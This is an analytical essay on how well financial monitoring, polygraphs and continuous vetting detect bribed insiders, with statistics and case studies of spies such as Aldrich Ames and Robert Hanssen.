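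The National Research Council calculated that if the same test were given to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83–98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. Among the employees who failed, 0.5–5% would be guilty. The council found that the base rate affects the number of false positives per spy caught far more than the test's accuracy or threshold does.

Passing the test means little when the threshold is set to avoid false alarms. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, about one in 1,245 of those who pass is still a spy. The council met officials who believed that passing cleared a person of suspicion, and it worried that they might relax other precautions. It also thought some agencies were using such thresholds. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 3% of people gave significant responses or substantive information. The council inferred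 from this that most major security threats who took the test would pass.

The council's study focused on the US Energy Department's laboratories. The department later reduced the number of employees covered by its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500 in 2006–2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The base-rate problem applies to payments as well as polygraphs, but one of the National Research Council's objections to the polygraph applies less well to payments. The council noted that doctors can use an imperfect screening test if a more accurate test is available for the people it flags, and that the polygraph has no such follow-up. A suspicious payment often has one, because an investigator can ask who sent the money and why, and check the answer against records that the worker doesn't control.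 The 1,598 innocent employees who failed the polygraph would have had no comparable way to clear themselves.

### Why ordinary operation does not reveal sensitivity

The invented employer flags three bribed workers and misses two. If it investigates only the flagged workers and judges each case correctly, it will know only about the three its monitoring caught, so the monitoring's sensitivity will appear to be 100%. Medical researchers call this verification bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that sensitivity comes out too high if doctors use the definitive test only on patients whose first test was positive.

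The usual remedy is to check some of the people who tested negative. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* suggests choosing them at random, but cautions that the sample must be large enough to include an adequate number of missed cases. That is impractical when the base rate is low. The employer has about 4,900 unflagged workers, two of whom take bribes. If it fully investigated 500 of them at random, five times its normal workload, it would have only about a one in five chance of finding at least one of the two.

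Even an employer that later identified every bribed worker would have too few cases to measure its screening's sensitivity precisely. If a defector named all five bribed workers and the employer had flagged three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would run from about 15% to 95%. Collecting cases over many years would narrow the range, but the rules, staff and methods of payment would probably change in that time. The National Research Council found that federal agencies using polygraphs for screening did not even record results in a form that would let anyone measure accuracy.

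Sensitivity may also fall as guilty people become rarer, although the two are separate terms in Bayes' rule. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Airport screeners and radiologists also miss more targets when targets are rare. It is uncertain whether the same happens when someone reads a financial file, which is slower work than glancing at an image. But a reviewer who has cleared 60 innocent colleagues in a row may well give the next one less attention.

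### Planting test payments

A seeded test avoids the shortage of real cases by creating harmless ones. The employer arranges simulated illicit payments with workers who have agreed to take part, then counts how many its monitoring catches. It can also count the misses, because it knows about every planted payment.

If the monitoring catches all 30 of 30 planted payments, the miss rate could still be above zero. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, shows how to find the upper limit. If p is the miss rate and n the number of independent tests, the chance of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence:

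(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 9.5%

The limit is roughly 3/n, which gives 10% here. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who might conclude that a complication never happens because they have not yet seen it. The limit falls slowly as tests accumulate. To bring it below 5%, the employer would have to catch 59 out of 59 payments, and to bring it below 1%, 299 out of 299. If the employer missed one payment out of 30, the limit would rise to about 15%.

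A perfect score on a small test is therefore weak evidence. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), two language models each caught all four threats in a test, with false-positive rates of about 10% and 45%. By the same formula, a system that misses about half of all threats would still have a 5% chance of catching all four.

If the hypothetical employer's monitoring caught 18 of 30 planted payments, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 41% to 77%. That range is wide, but it is much narrower than the 15% to 95% the employer could get from five real cases, and the employer would not have to wait for a defector.

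These figures apply only to payments like the planted ones. Suppose the employer plants 30 bank transfers and catches them all, but half of real bribes arrive as cash. It can be fairly confident of catching over 90% of bribes sent by similar transfers, but the test didn't cover cash, so it could be catching as few as 45% of all bribes. Thirty near-identical transfers in the same week would also be closer to one test than to 30. A payer who learned what the employer plants could pay in some other way.

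The employer also has to decide at which stage of detection to plant a test case. A fake alert in an investigator's queue tests only the investigation and its conclusion. A real transfer to a cooperating worker's account also tests whether the monitoring system captures the payment and flags it. The worker has to lie about where the money came from, as a bribed worker would, so that the test shows whether the investigator reaches the right conclusion.

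Planted cases might also make reviewers more alert. Many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a similar idea on 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only one display in ten. When the researchers added displays they knew contained a T and told the students whether they had found it, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often the researchers had planted it.

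The evidence is mixed, however. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. If planted payments do sharpen reviewers' attention, an employer that tests for a month and then stops will overestimate how well its monitoring usually works. It would need to keep planting them, unannounced, for the result to apply to an ordinary night shift.

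## What the records of continuous vetting show

No agency appears to have published results from planting test payments among cleared workers. The public evidence consists of the rules on which records an employer may check and a few years of figures on alerts from continuous vetting.

### What the law allows an employer to see

*Executive Order 12968* (1995) requires Americans to sign a consent form before they get access to classified information. The form lets investigators obtain their bank records, credit reports and records of foreign travel for as long as they have access and for three years afterwards.

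However, investigators can use this consent to request records only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the person is passing secrets to a foreign power, if they have credible information that the person has run up excessive debts or acquired unexplained wealth, or if a foreign power has obtained secrets that the person could have disclosed. The U.S. Code's *Requests by authorized investigative agencies* (50 U.S.C. 3162) repeats these conditions and requires a senior official to certify each request. The bank then has 30 days to provide the records, and the agency can in some cases forbid it to tell anyone about the request. The statute does not override the confidentiality of tax returns.

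These rules are better suited to catching a spy than to catching the technician. If her cabinet holds a pathogen and the person paying her doesn't work for a foreign state, only the condition about debt or unexplained wealth could apply to her. The best place to find unexplained wealth is her bank records, but investigators can't get them under these rules until they have credible information about the wealth. A colleague would first have to notice something like a new car, or her bank would have to report a deposit. Other laws give investigators more ways to get bank records, but those too usually start from a suspicion.

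The order requires more of people who regularly need especially sensitive information, such as the identities of covert agents or the design of nuclear weapons. They must file a financial disclosure report that also covers their spouse and dependent children, and the head of the agency can make some of them file every year. Even these reports would not cover a payment toward a brother's mortgage.

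Cleared workers must also report certain things about themselves. According to *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, this duty covers people with access to classified information and people in sensitive positions. *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*, Jones's guide for job seekers with clearances, notes that the duty continues alongside the automated checks, and that an alert looks different if the worker has already disclosed the matter. An honest worker who inherits money can therefore explain it before it triggers an alert. A bribed worker could report a false inheritance, but that would put a false statement on file that can be checked.

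Reviewers judge what they find against a common set of national standards. According to Compass Rose Legal Group's *Adjudicative Guidelines (SEAD 4)*, these took effect in June 2017 and comprise 13 guidelines, one of which covers finances. The Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* applies these standards both to people who handle special nuclear material and to those who see classified information.

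The financial guideline has long covered two different worries, debt and unexplained affluence. An older version, in the U.S. Army's *Financial Considerations*, warns that overextended people may turn to crime for money and that unexplained affluence often comes from profitable crime. In FindLaw's *Guideline F—Financial considerations*, also an older text, a legal source for the affluence counts in a person's favour. Debt might lead the technician to accept a bribe, while unexplained affluence might be the bribe money.

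### What the checks routinely collect

DCSA's *Vetting Risk Operations Center Industry Briefing* (2020) lists the same seven categories of data as the agency's current description. Three of them (suspicious financial activity, credit and public records) mostly concern money. Federal News Network reported in 2022 that DCSA had enrolled the Defense Department's whole cleared population by the previous autumn, but that the system then covered only crime, terrorism and eligibility. The agency was adding the financial categories in 2022.

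People in national security positions now get the fuller set of checks, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. The council, which oversees the reform of federal vetting, expects to move them to the next stage in fiscal 2028.

None of these categories shows the employer a worker's bank account. A credit file lists loans, credit cards and missed payments, but not normally the deposits into a current account or its balance. Public records can reveal a bankruptcy, a court judgment or the purchase of a house. The data on suspicious financial activity come from reports that banks have chosen to file. If $40,000 arrived in the technician's account and her bank did not find it suspicious, all three checks could miss it.

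A credit check can even become less useful once the bribe arrives. If the technician is two months behind on her credit card and uses some of the bribe to catch up, her credit file improves and she no longer looks like someone who needs money.

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 reports that DCSA stopped periodic reinvestigations at the end of June, with a few exceptions. Contractors with clearances still fill in a long questionnaire every five years, according to Jones, but a worker who triggers no alerts may never meet an investigator again.

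Ending reinvestigations probably saves a great deal of wasted effort, but it also removes one of the few ways to learn what the automated checks miss. An agency could have roughly estimated the checks' sensitivity by counting the cases in which a reinvestigation found a problem in someone the checks had never flagged. The estimate would have been too high, because reinvestigations also miss problems, but better than none.

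### Comparing income with spending and savings

An employer that could see a worker's whole finances would not need to spot the bribe as it arrived. It could compare what she earns with what she spends and saves:

unexplained money = spending + increase in net worth − known income

Net worth is what a person owns minus what she owes, so paying off a loan raises it. Gains from rising house and share prices have to be left out, because nobody paid the worker that money. Suppose a worker takes home $70,000 in a year and spends $62,000. Her savings and other assets grow by $30,000, and her debts stay the same. She could have saved only $8,000 from her pay, so $22,000 is unexplained.

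The $22,000 could easily have an innocent source. Her parents might have given her $6,000 for her wedding, her sister might have lent her $9,000 without paperwork, and her husband might have earned $7,000 from weekend jobs. A bribed worker could give the same explanations. A loan doesn't raise her net worth, but it will appear to if the employer sees the money and not the debt.

Because many households have gaps like this, the employer can't investigate every small one, and payments below a certain size disappear among them. An invented example gives an idea of the size. Assume that the typical error (the standard deviation) is $6,000 in the employer's estimate of spending, $5,000 in its knowledge of gifts and family loans, and $4,000 in its knowledge of the husband's income. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve around zero, they combine to about $8,800:

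√(6,000² + 5,000² + 4,000²) ≈ 8,800

To keep its false-positive rate at 2%, the employer would have to ignore any gap below about $18,000. The chance of flagging a bribed worker then depends heavily on how much she received that year.

| Bribe received in the year | Chance that the gap exceeds $18,000 |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 7% |
| $10,000 | 18% |
| $20,000 | 59% |
| $40,000 | 99% |

If the technician received her $40,000 at once, this employer would almost certainly notice. If she received $10,000 a year for four years, each yearly comparison would probably miss her. The four comparisons together would have about a 55% chance of flagging her at least once, but they would also flag 8% of innocent workers. The employer would do better to add up all four years and flag any total gap above $36,000. That would catch her 59% of the time and flag only 2% of innocent workers, because the bribes add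 up while random errors partly cancel out.

Some errors accumulate instead of cancelling out. If the employee's husband earns $5,000 a year that the employer doesn't know about, an innocent household will have a gap of $20,000 after four years. An account in his name alone may also be out of reach, because the statute on bank records covers people who have consented as a condition of access, and he has not. If the couple share their bills, their spending could also look inconsistent with one salary.

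The comparison also fails if the worker spends her bribe in cash and the employer measures spending from her bank statements. Suppose the technician's household costs $62,000 a year to run, and she pays for $20,000 of that with cash from the bribe. Her statements show spending of $42,000 and savings of $28,000, which add up to her $70,000 of take-home pay, so there is no gap. An investigator would have to notice that the family's food and cars were typical of a household spending $62,000 rather than the recorded $42,000.

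Continuous vetting does not collect all the data needed for this comparison. The employer knows the worker's pay, and a credit file lists most of her debts, but her savings and spending appear only in financial disclosures or bank records. A laboratory where 50 people can open one cabinet might make fuller disclosure a condition of the job. Some good candidates would then refuse to let an employer read their bank statements, and in some countries privacy law may forbid the request.

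### What vetting inherits from the banks

Most of the information that continuous vetting can provide about money received, as opposed to money owed, comes through banks. The executive order lets agencies ask the Treasury to search its databases as part of any background investigation. According to the Federal Register, these databases hold reports on large cash transactions, currency carried across borders and foreign accounts, as well as smaller transactions that banks have reported as possible laundering. The automated checks for suspicious financial activity do similar searches in the years between investigations.

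Banks' reporting rules were designed with money laundering in mind. According to the IRS, the US tax agency, a bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) when suspicious transactions involve or add up to at least $5,000. The threshold is $2,000 for a money services business, such as a money transfer shop. A bank may still report smaller sums.

The bank doesn't know about the technician's access, and this is a bigger problem than the threshold. Neither the executive order nor the statute on bank records requires banks to watch cleared customers more closely than other customers.

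Vetting makes it less likely that a SAR will go unread. An automated check can match a SAR to the name of a cleared worker and send it to a reviewer. If banks filed reports on 1% of the innocent people in a workforce of 5,000 each year, there would be about 50 reports, which one person could investigate in less than a year.

In the earlier illustration, however, an employer that followed up every flag still caught only one bribe in eight. If that employer relies on the banks for its flags, no amount of extra investigation will raise the figure. A separate source could. If colleagues or financial disclosures had an independent 20% chance of revealing each bribed worker, the two sources together would catch 30%, more than twice as many as the bank reports alone:

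1 − (1 − 0.125) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.30

The two sources may not be fully independent. A worker's bank and her colleagues might both notice lavish spending, and both might miss payments that she keeps at home in cash without changing how she lives.

### How many alerts the system produces

The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covering the end of 2025 gives the most useful rate. For every hundred people enrolled, continuous vetting produces an average of about 1.13 new actionable alerts a quarter. "New" means no one, including the worker, had already reported the matter.

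At that rate, a workforce of 5,000 would produce about 56 alerts a quarter, or 226 a year. If each took two working days to investigate, as in the earlier example, the employer would need a little over two investigators. That is affordable, and it is evidence that a small employer could follow up every alert from a system like this one.

The rate may not fit a cleared workforce exactly. Jones points out that it covers everyone enrolled, including people in public trust jobs, who may face fewer checks, and that no rate is published for cleared people alone. An actionable alert is also only information that needs review. Heather Green, who ran this work at DCSA, told Federal News Network that very few people ever receive one. That is true of any single quarter, but at a constant rate a hundred workers would generate about 45 alerts over ten years, so a past alert can't be strong evidence against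 anybody.

The rate of alerts also changes a great deal. GAO testimony in February 2026 on DCSA's computer systems put the alerts needing review at about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal 2023 and over 100,000 by the third quarter of fiscal 2025. Enrolment grew much less. The Defense Department alone had 3.6 million people enrolled by late 2021, and the total was still below five million in 2025, so alerts per person must have at least doubled.

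By measuring the bars on the council's chart, Jones estimates that actionable alerts peaked near 125,000 in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and fell to about 50,000 in the next. The council doesn't explain the drop. Federal workers' behavior is unlikely to have improved that much in three months. A more likely cause is a change in the checks or the rules, or a wave of newly enrolled people whose old problems all came up at once. Whatever the reason, an employer could not use the number of alerts to judge how many of its workers were in trouble, let alone how many were taking bribes.

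Follow-up has also come under strain. The council's supplemental metrics show that the backlog of alerts awaiting fuller investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. This looks like the problem banks and police have with SARs, though the system covers far fewer people. In its progress report for that quarter, the council rates risk management as "Poor", mainly because of delays in improving continuous vetting. A workforce of 5,000 with its own investigators could avoid the backlog, but not if it had to wait for a national agency to clear it.

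Jamison (2026), in *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*, reports that companies with cleared staff have complained about unresolved alerts. LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the defence contractor MANTECH, told an advisory committee in September 2026 that such alerts had stopped some employees from moving into new positions. She wanted DCSA to involve the companies' security officers in resolving them. Those officers are more likely than a distant reviewer to know, for example, that a worker's aunt has just died. If they play little part, the system wastes some of the knowledge that ought to be a small employer's main advantage over a bank. DCSA has also had trouble reaching some of the people who set off alerts.

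### How early the alerts arrive

In the same Performance Accountability Council report that gives the 1.13 figure, DCSA estimates that continuous vetting finds problem behaviour an average of three years earlier in high-risk positions and seven years earlier in moderate-risk ones. These figures probably don't measure how quickly the system catches wrongdoing.

DCSA gave similar figures in its 2020 briefing: two years and seven months for Top Secret clearances, and seven years and one month for Secret ones. It measured the time from the alert to when the next reinvestigation was due to begin. If the technician takes her first payment in January and an alert arrives in October, three years before her next reinvestigation is due, the alert counts as three years early even though it came nine months after the payment.

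The reinvestigation schedule explains much of this result. If reinvestigations took place every five years and alerts arrived at random times, the average alert would come two and a half years before the next reinvestigation, which is almost exactly the Top Secret figure. For Secret clearances, which had a ten-year cycle, random timing would give five years, so the reported seven suggests that alerts tended to arrive early in the cycle. Some of those alerts may have been for old problems that were found when people first enrolled in continuous vetting.

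Continuous vetting is still an improvement on a check every five or ten years, and an employer would much rather learn of a problem three years sooner. But the estimate covers only problems that raised an alert, so it doesn't show how long the average bribery scheme lasts before detection, or how many are never detected.

### What the alerts are about

The most detailed public breakdown by subject is several years old. The ClearanceJobs Blog's *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics* reports that by June 2019 the Defense Department's programme had enrolled about 1,347,000 people and received 81,260 alerts since fiscal 2017.

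| Subject | Alerts | Share as published |
|---|---|---|
| Finances | 30,858 | 55% |
| Criminal conduct | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
| Sexual behaviour | 813 | 2% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | Under 1% |
| Personal conduct | 9 | Under 1% |

The categories add up to only 55,642 of the 81,260 alerts, which leaves 25,618 unaccounted for, and the percentages are shares of the smaller total. The listed financial alerts make up 38% of all alerts, and the true share would be about 70% if every missing alert also concerned finances. Finances were the most common subject unless nearly two-thirds of the missing alerts concerned crime.

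Financial issues are also the most common reason for denying clearances. ClearanceJobs' *Top Reasons for Security Clearance Denial in 2019* (2020) counts 1,066 appeals against initial denials by the Defense Department through October 2019. Financial issues played a part in 522 of them, more than twice as many as any other issue. A case could involve several issues, and the count excludes people who didn't appeal.

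Most of the financial alerts probably concern debt, so they don't show that about half of vetting is a search for bribes. Missed payments are common in credit files, whereas sudden wealth is rarer and shows up less often in the records that DCSA checks. None of these sources separates debt from unexplained affluence, so this is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

Alerts about debt can still help to prevent bribery. If the technician's employer noticed her missed payments and helped her refinance, she might turn down the $40,000. But this depends on the payer choosing someone in debt, because a worker with healthy finances who simply wants the $40,000 would not trigger an alert.

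Figures from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) sort alerts by seriousness instead of subject. According to Jamison, the department handled more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026. It classed 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high, and took an average of 13 days to review them. Two per cent of 500,000 is about 10,000 high-risk alerts, but there is no figure for how many of those turned out to involve serious wrongdoing.

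The DHS total is also ten times the roughly 50,000 actionable alerts the whole government produced in a recent quarter. DHS must be counting something else, perhaps every match the software finds before anyone removes duplicates and facts already on file. An employer that planned its staffing from the DHS figures would expect far more alerts than the council's rate implies, which is about one a week for each thousand workers.

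### How reliable the figures are

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) examined 305 vetting statistics that seven government agencies were supposed to supply for one quarter of 2024. It found that 118 were inaccurate and another 73 were incomplete, together 63% of the total. More than half of the inaccurate ones were wrong by 50% or more.

Thirteen of the 305 figures concerned continuous vetting, and only one of those passed. Six measured the average time agencies took to resolve an alert. Two of these were inaccurate, and the agencies had not provided the other four. The remaining seven measured the average time taken to remove a person's access after a confirmed alert, and six were missing. The removal time is arguably the most important figure for the technician's employer, because it determines whether she works another night shift with access to the cabinet.

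GAO mostly compared the totals that agencies reported with totals worked out from the agencies' own case files. This comparison could not reveal errors in the files themselves. GAO also did not test the number of alerts. The rate of 1.13 per hundred may be accurate, but nobody outside the government appears to have checked it. ODNI officials told GAO that, apart from figures on timeliness, they did not use the data they collected to assess progress toward their goals.

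Better statistics of the same kind would not answer the main question. There is no published count of the bribes that continuous vetting has caught, or of those it missed that were later discovered by other means. The public figures also don't show how many alerts ended with a worker losing access, or how many of those cases involved money from an outsider. Some of this information may exist in classified form, since an agency that had caught a bribed worker through a bank report would have good reason to keep its method secret.

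Jamison reports that a DCSA official told the same advisory committee that the agency is collecting more information on how it manages and resolves alerts. If DCSA recorded unexplained money separately from debt, along with the outcome of each case, it could calculate the precision of its financial alerts. Estimating their sensitivity would also require cases discovered by other means.

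## What cases of paid insiders show

A few cases of bribed insiders are public because a court or an official inquiry examined the spy's finances after the arrest. The best documented case is that of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, and later to Russia, for almost nine years. His bank reported some of his deposits to the government, and a colleague warned the CIA that he was living beyond his means. The CIA first requested his bank records more than two and a half years after that warning.

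### How Ames received and spent the money

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case and Its Implications* (1994) draws heavily on an investigation by the CIA's inspector general. In the spring of 1985, Ames ran a CIA branch that checked whether the agency's Soviet sources were genuine and safe. A divorce had left him in debt, and he offered the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, some secrets for $50,000. He received the money in cash on 17 May and, by his own account, thought he was done with the KGB. But on 13 June, without any promise of more money, he handed over documents identifying more than ten of the CIA's and FBI's most important Soviet sources. Ten of the people he betrayed were later executed.

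The KGB went on to give him between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at a time, often at lunches with a Soviet diplomat whom the CIA thought he was trying to recruit. By May 1989 he had received about $1.8 million, and the total may have reached $2.5 million. He usually split the cash into deposits of less than $10,000 to stay below the bank reporting threshold. After a meeting in Caracas in 1992, for example, he made 12 deposits totalling $86,700. While stationed in Rome, he also carried cash to Switzerland and put at least $950,000 into two accounts there.

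He made little effort to hide his spending. In 1989 he bought a house for $540,000 without a mortgage, and he bought two Jaguars within three years. Between April 1985 and November 1993 he took home $336,164 in pay and spent at least $1,397,300. Comparing his income with his spending and savings, as described earlier, would have left more than $1 million unexplained, even before counting the savings.

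### The bank's reports and the colleague's tip

In March 1994, the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Overlooked Red Flag From Ameses' Bank* reported, citing unnamed government sources, that Dominion Bank of Virginia had filed at least two reports on Ames and his wife, Rosario. The bank suspected the couple of deliberately keeping their deposits under $10,000. It sent the reports to the IRS, which at the time received more than 10 million currency reports a year and flagged about 75,000 of them as suspicious. A congressional staff member told the newspaper that the IRS didn't usually pass such reports to the FBI or CIA, but that either agency could probably get them by asking about a person by name.

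By November 1989, a colleague who knew Ames well had told the CIA that he had had little money before he went to Rome and now seemed rich. The colleague also knew that Rosario's family in Colombia was not wealthy and that Ames had had access to the cases the KGB had broken up. A CIA investigator asked the Customs Service about currency transactions and searched public records, finding Ames's house but no mortgage. In January 1990 the Treasury replied with three transactions: cash deposits of about $13,000 and $15,000, and an exchange of Italian lira worth $22,107.

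The Los Angeles Times reported that the CIA never asked for the bank's reports. The later Senate account shows that the CIA did ask the government for currency records and got an answer within about two months of the tip. All three transactions were above $10,000, so a bank would have had to report them whether or not they looked suspicious. The answer may not have included Dominion's reports on the smaller deposits, or the bank may not have filed them yet, since the newspaper's sources dated them only to the late 1980s or early 1990s.

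The CIA failed to request Ames's account records in time, though they would have shown deposits of every size. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the law the CIA used to get the records in 1992 was already available in 1989. The banks had this evidence but didn't know, as the CIA did, that Ames had access to the names of Soviet sources.

### Why the inquiry took so long

The CIA had assigned only one investigator to the job. In January 1990, the month the Treasury replied, he began two months of training, and nobody took over his work. When he came back, his superiors sent him abroad to interview a source in another case, then to Europe to find out what East German intelligence files contained. In August, a defector claimed that the KGB had recruited a different CIA officer in the 1970s. Investigators pursued that lead for over a year before judging it unreliable.

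The investigator returned briefly to Ames in September 1990 and ran a routine credit check, which showed nothing unusual but listed the local banks where Ames had accounts. In December the investigator asked the CIA's Office of Security to reinvestigate Ames, and the office checked only his credit union. Ames had borrowed $25,000 there towards a Jaguar, and the loan made him look less suspicious. Officials in the office later said they hadn't known they could legally ask other banks.

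Several colleagues interviewed for the reinvestigation said that Ames lived well beyond his salary. One said he wouldn't be surprised if Ames turned out to be a spy, then took it back. The officer who reviewed the interviews saw no sign of espionage in them.

Ames took a polygraph test on the day the Office of Security received the interviews, so his examiner hadn't seen them. The examiner asked whether he was concealing any financial difficulties, a question better suited to finding someone who might be tempted by a bribe than someone who had already received more than $1 million. Ames answered no and showed no sign of deception. He reacted to a question about foreign contacts, but passed a second session four days later. He had also passed a test in 1986, a year after he began spying.

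Ames had prepared an explanation for his wealth. He let colleagues believe that Rosario came from a rich family, and he had a notarised letter that described the money for the house as a gift from her mother. In July 1991 a CIA officer in Bogotá reported, on very limited information, that the family was well known and financially stable. The report seemed to confirm his story, and the CIA put its inquiry on hold in the autumn.

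Investigators had a recent reason to find Ames's story believable when he attributed his wealth to his wife's family in Colombia. In 1988 a tip had led the same investigator to another employee in Ames's division who was spending far more than he or she earned, and an inquiry lasting about a year found that the money came from a spouse's inheritance. In Ames's case, the colleague who reported him knew the couple well enough to contradict his story, and bank records could have settled the question. When investigators finally traced the large transfers into his American accounts, they found that most came from his own account in Zurich, not from Colombia.

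### Matching deposits to meetings

In 1991 the CIA and FBI set up a joint team, which identified 198 CIA employees with access to the betrayed cases and picked out 29, including Ames, for closer attention. The team chose to examine only Ames's finances, because he was the only one of the 29 already known to have unexplained wealth. The first requests to financial institutions went out in June 1992. Credit card companies replied that Ames and his wife were charging as much as $20,000 to $30,000 a month. In August a bank reported deposits of hundreds of thousands of dollars since 1985.

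A member of the team had been compiling a chronology of Ames's activities, including his meetings with the Soviet diplomat. According to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Performance in Uncovering the Espionage Activities* (1997), Ames made large cash deposits on the next business day after several of those meetings. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that investigators could have matched the deposits to the meetings as early as 1986, but nobody asked for the bank records until the summer of 1992.

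An invented calculation shows why this was such strong evidence. Suppose an innocent person makes a large cash deposit on one business day in 20, and that the dates have nothing to do with the meetings. The chance that deposits would follow each of three particular meetings on the next business day is:

(1/20)³ = 1/8,000

The inspector general found that only about 40 CIA employees had access to all the betrayed cases. If all 40 were innocent and had held similar meetings, there would be only a 0.5% chance of any of them showing this pattern. Among a bank's 10 million customers, the same test would pick out about 1,250 innocent people. The bank couldn't have run the test anyway, since it didn't know when the meetings took place.

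The Ames case is good evidence that an employer can learn more from bank records than a bank can. But the test depended on knowing when Ames had met the person paying him, and on having several meetings to compare. The technician's employer might have only the date someone opened the cabinet. With one date instead of three, the same test would flag one innocent worker in 20, so a flag would justify a few questions but prove very little.

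### What faster detection could have prevented

The joint team began to brief the FBI in January 1993, and FBI agents arrested Ames in February 1994. The arrest came eight years and nine months after his first payment, and four years and three months after his colleague's tip. If the CIA had requested his bank records in 1989, it could probably have prevented years of spying.

Bank screening could not have prevented the worst of the damage, because Ames gave away the most important sources only 27 days after the first payment. Even under today's rules, a bank that judged his first deposit suspicious on the day he made it would have 30 days to file a report. The technician could also act before a report is filed, since he may need only one night to do what the payer wants. If the payment is made afterwards, detecting it can't provide any warning, though it may stop him from doing it again.

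The Soviets also promised Ames money that he never collected, so no search of his accounts would have revealed it. In late 1985 they told him they were setting aside another $2 million for him, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reports that this promise "sealed his cooperation". In November 1993 his handlers said they were holding $1.9 million. Someone bribing the technician could likewise promise to pay her after she left the laboratory, if she trusted the payer to keep the promise.

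Ames's payments left many traces, and both his bank and his colleague flagged them. The failures came in investigating the payments and judging his explanation. Today's continuous vetting automatically matches SARs to cleared workers, which should get them to a reviewer sooner, but the reviewer would still have to ask for more records and doubt a plausible story. Ames was also much easier to detect than the technician would be, because he received millions and spent freely.

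### Other paid insiders

Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, started selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He came under suspicion in late 1995, when his answers in routine polygraph tests suggested deception. Investigators then examined his finances and found unexplained deposits that followed trips abroad. The FBI arrested him in November 1996. As in Ames's case, bank records helped to confirm a suspicion that already existed.

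Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that he had put much of the KGB's cash into a savings account in his own name. The FBI never gave him a polygraph test during his career as a spy, and for years it suspected an innocent CIA officer instead. It identified Hanssen only after a Russian source supplied material from the KGB's file on him. The savings account could have exposed him much earlier if the FBI had had a reason to look at it.

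More recent cases involve much less money. Wenheng Zhao, a US Navy sailor with a security clearance, took $14,866 from a Chinese intelligence officer in at least 14 payments, averaging roughly $1,000. Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst with a Top Secret clearance, took about $42,000 from a contact he suspected had links to the Chinese government. Prosecutors described the payments in both cases but do not appear to have said what first drew attention to either man.

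| Person | Amount received | Form | Time from start to arrest | First lead made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | About $2.5 million | Cash | 8 years 9 months | Lost sources, then a colleague's tip about his spending |
| Nicholson | About $300,000 | Mostly cash | About 2½ years | Polygraph |
| Hanssen | Over $600,000 | Cash and diamonds | Over 20 years, with breaks | Material from a Russian source |
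| Zhao | $14,866 | At least 14 small payments | About 2 years | Not disclosed |
| Schultz | About $42,000 | A series of payments | Under 2 years | Not disclosed |

Of the five, only Ames is publicly known to have been first singled out because of his money, and that lead came from a colleague who had noticed his house, not from a bank. The two recent cases are closer to the technician's. Schultz received almost exactly what the technician was offered. Zhao received about $7,000 a year, which the previous section's yearly comparison of income with spending would usually miss.

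### How much spies receive

Larger collections of cases show whether such sums are typical. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* describes a Defense Security Service database of 148 Americans involved in espionage between 1945 and 1998, compiled from media reports, trial records and other unclassified documents. It includes estimates of the money received in 115 cases.

| Money received | Cases | Share of the 115 |
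|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51 | 44% |
| Up to $1,000 | 14 | 12% |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 16 | 14% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 22 | 19% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 8 | 7% |
| Over $1 million | 4 | 3% |

Of the 64 people who received anything, 30 got less than $10,000. Even perfect monitoring of payments could have found at most 64 of the 115 spies, or 56%. Monitoring that picked up only totals of $10,000 or more could have found at most 34, or 30%. (The text accompanying the table says that ten people received $100,000 or more, but the table adds up to 12.)

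These sums are an unreliable guide to the price of a bribe. Of the spies in the database, 26% were caught at their first attempt and 47% within a year, so many had little time to collect. A spy who would have earned $200,000 over five years might appear in the table as having received nothing. The database also covers only espionage, not ordinary corruption such as smugglers' payments to border officers.

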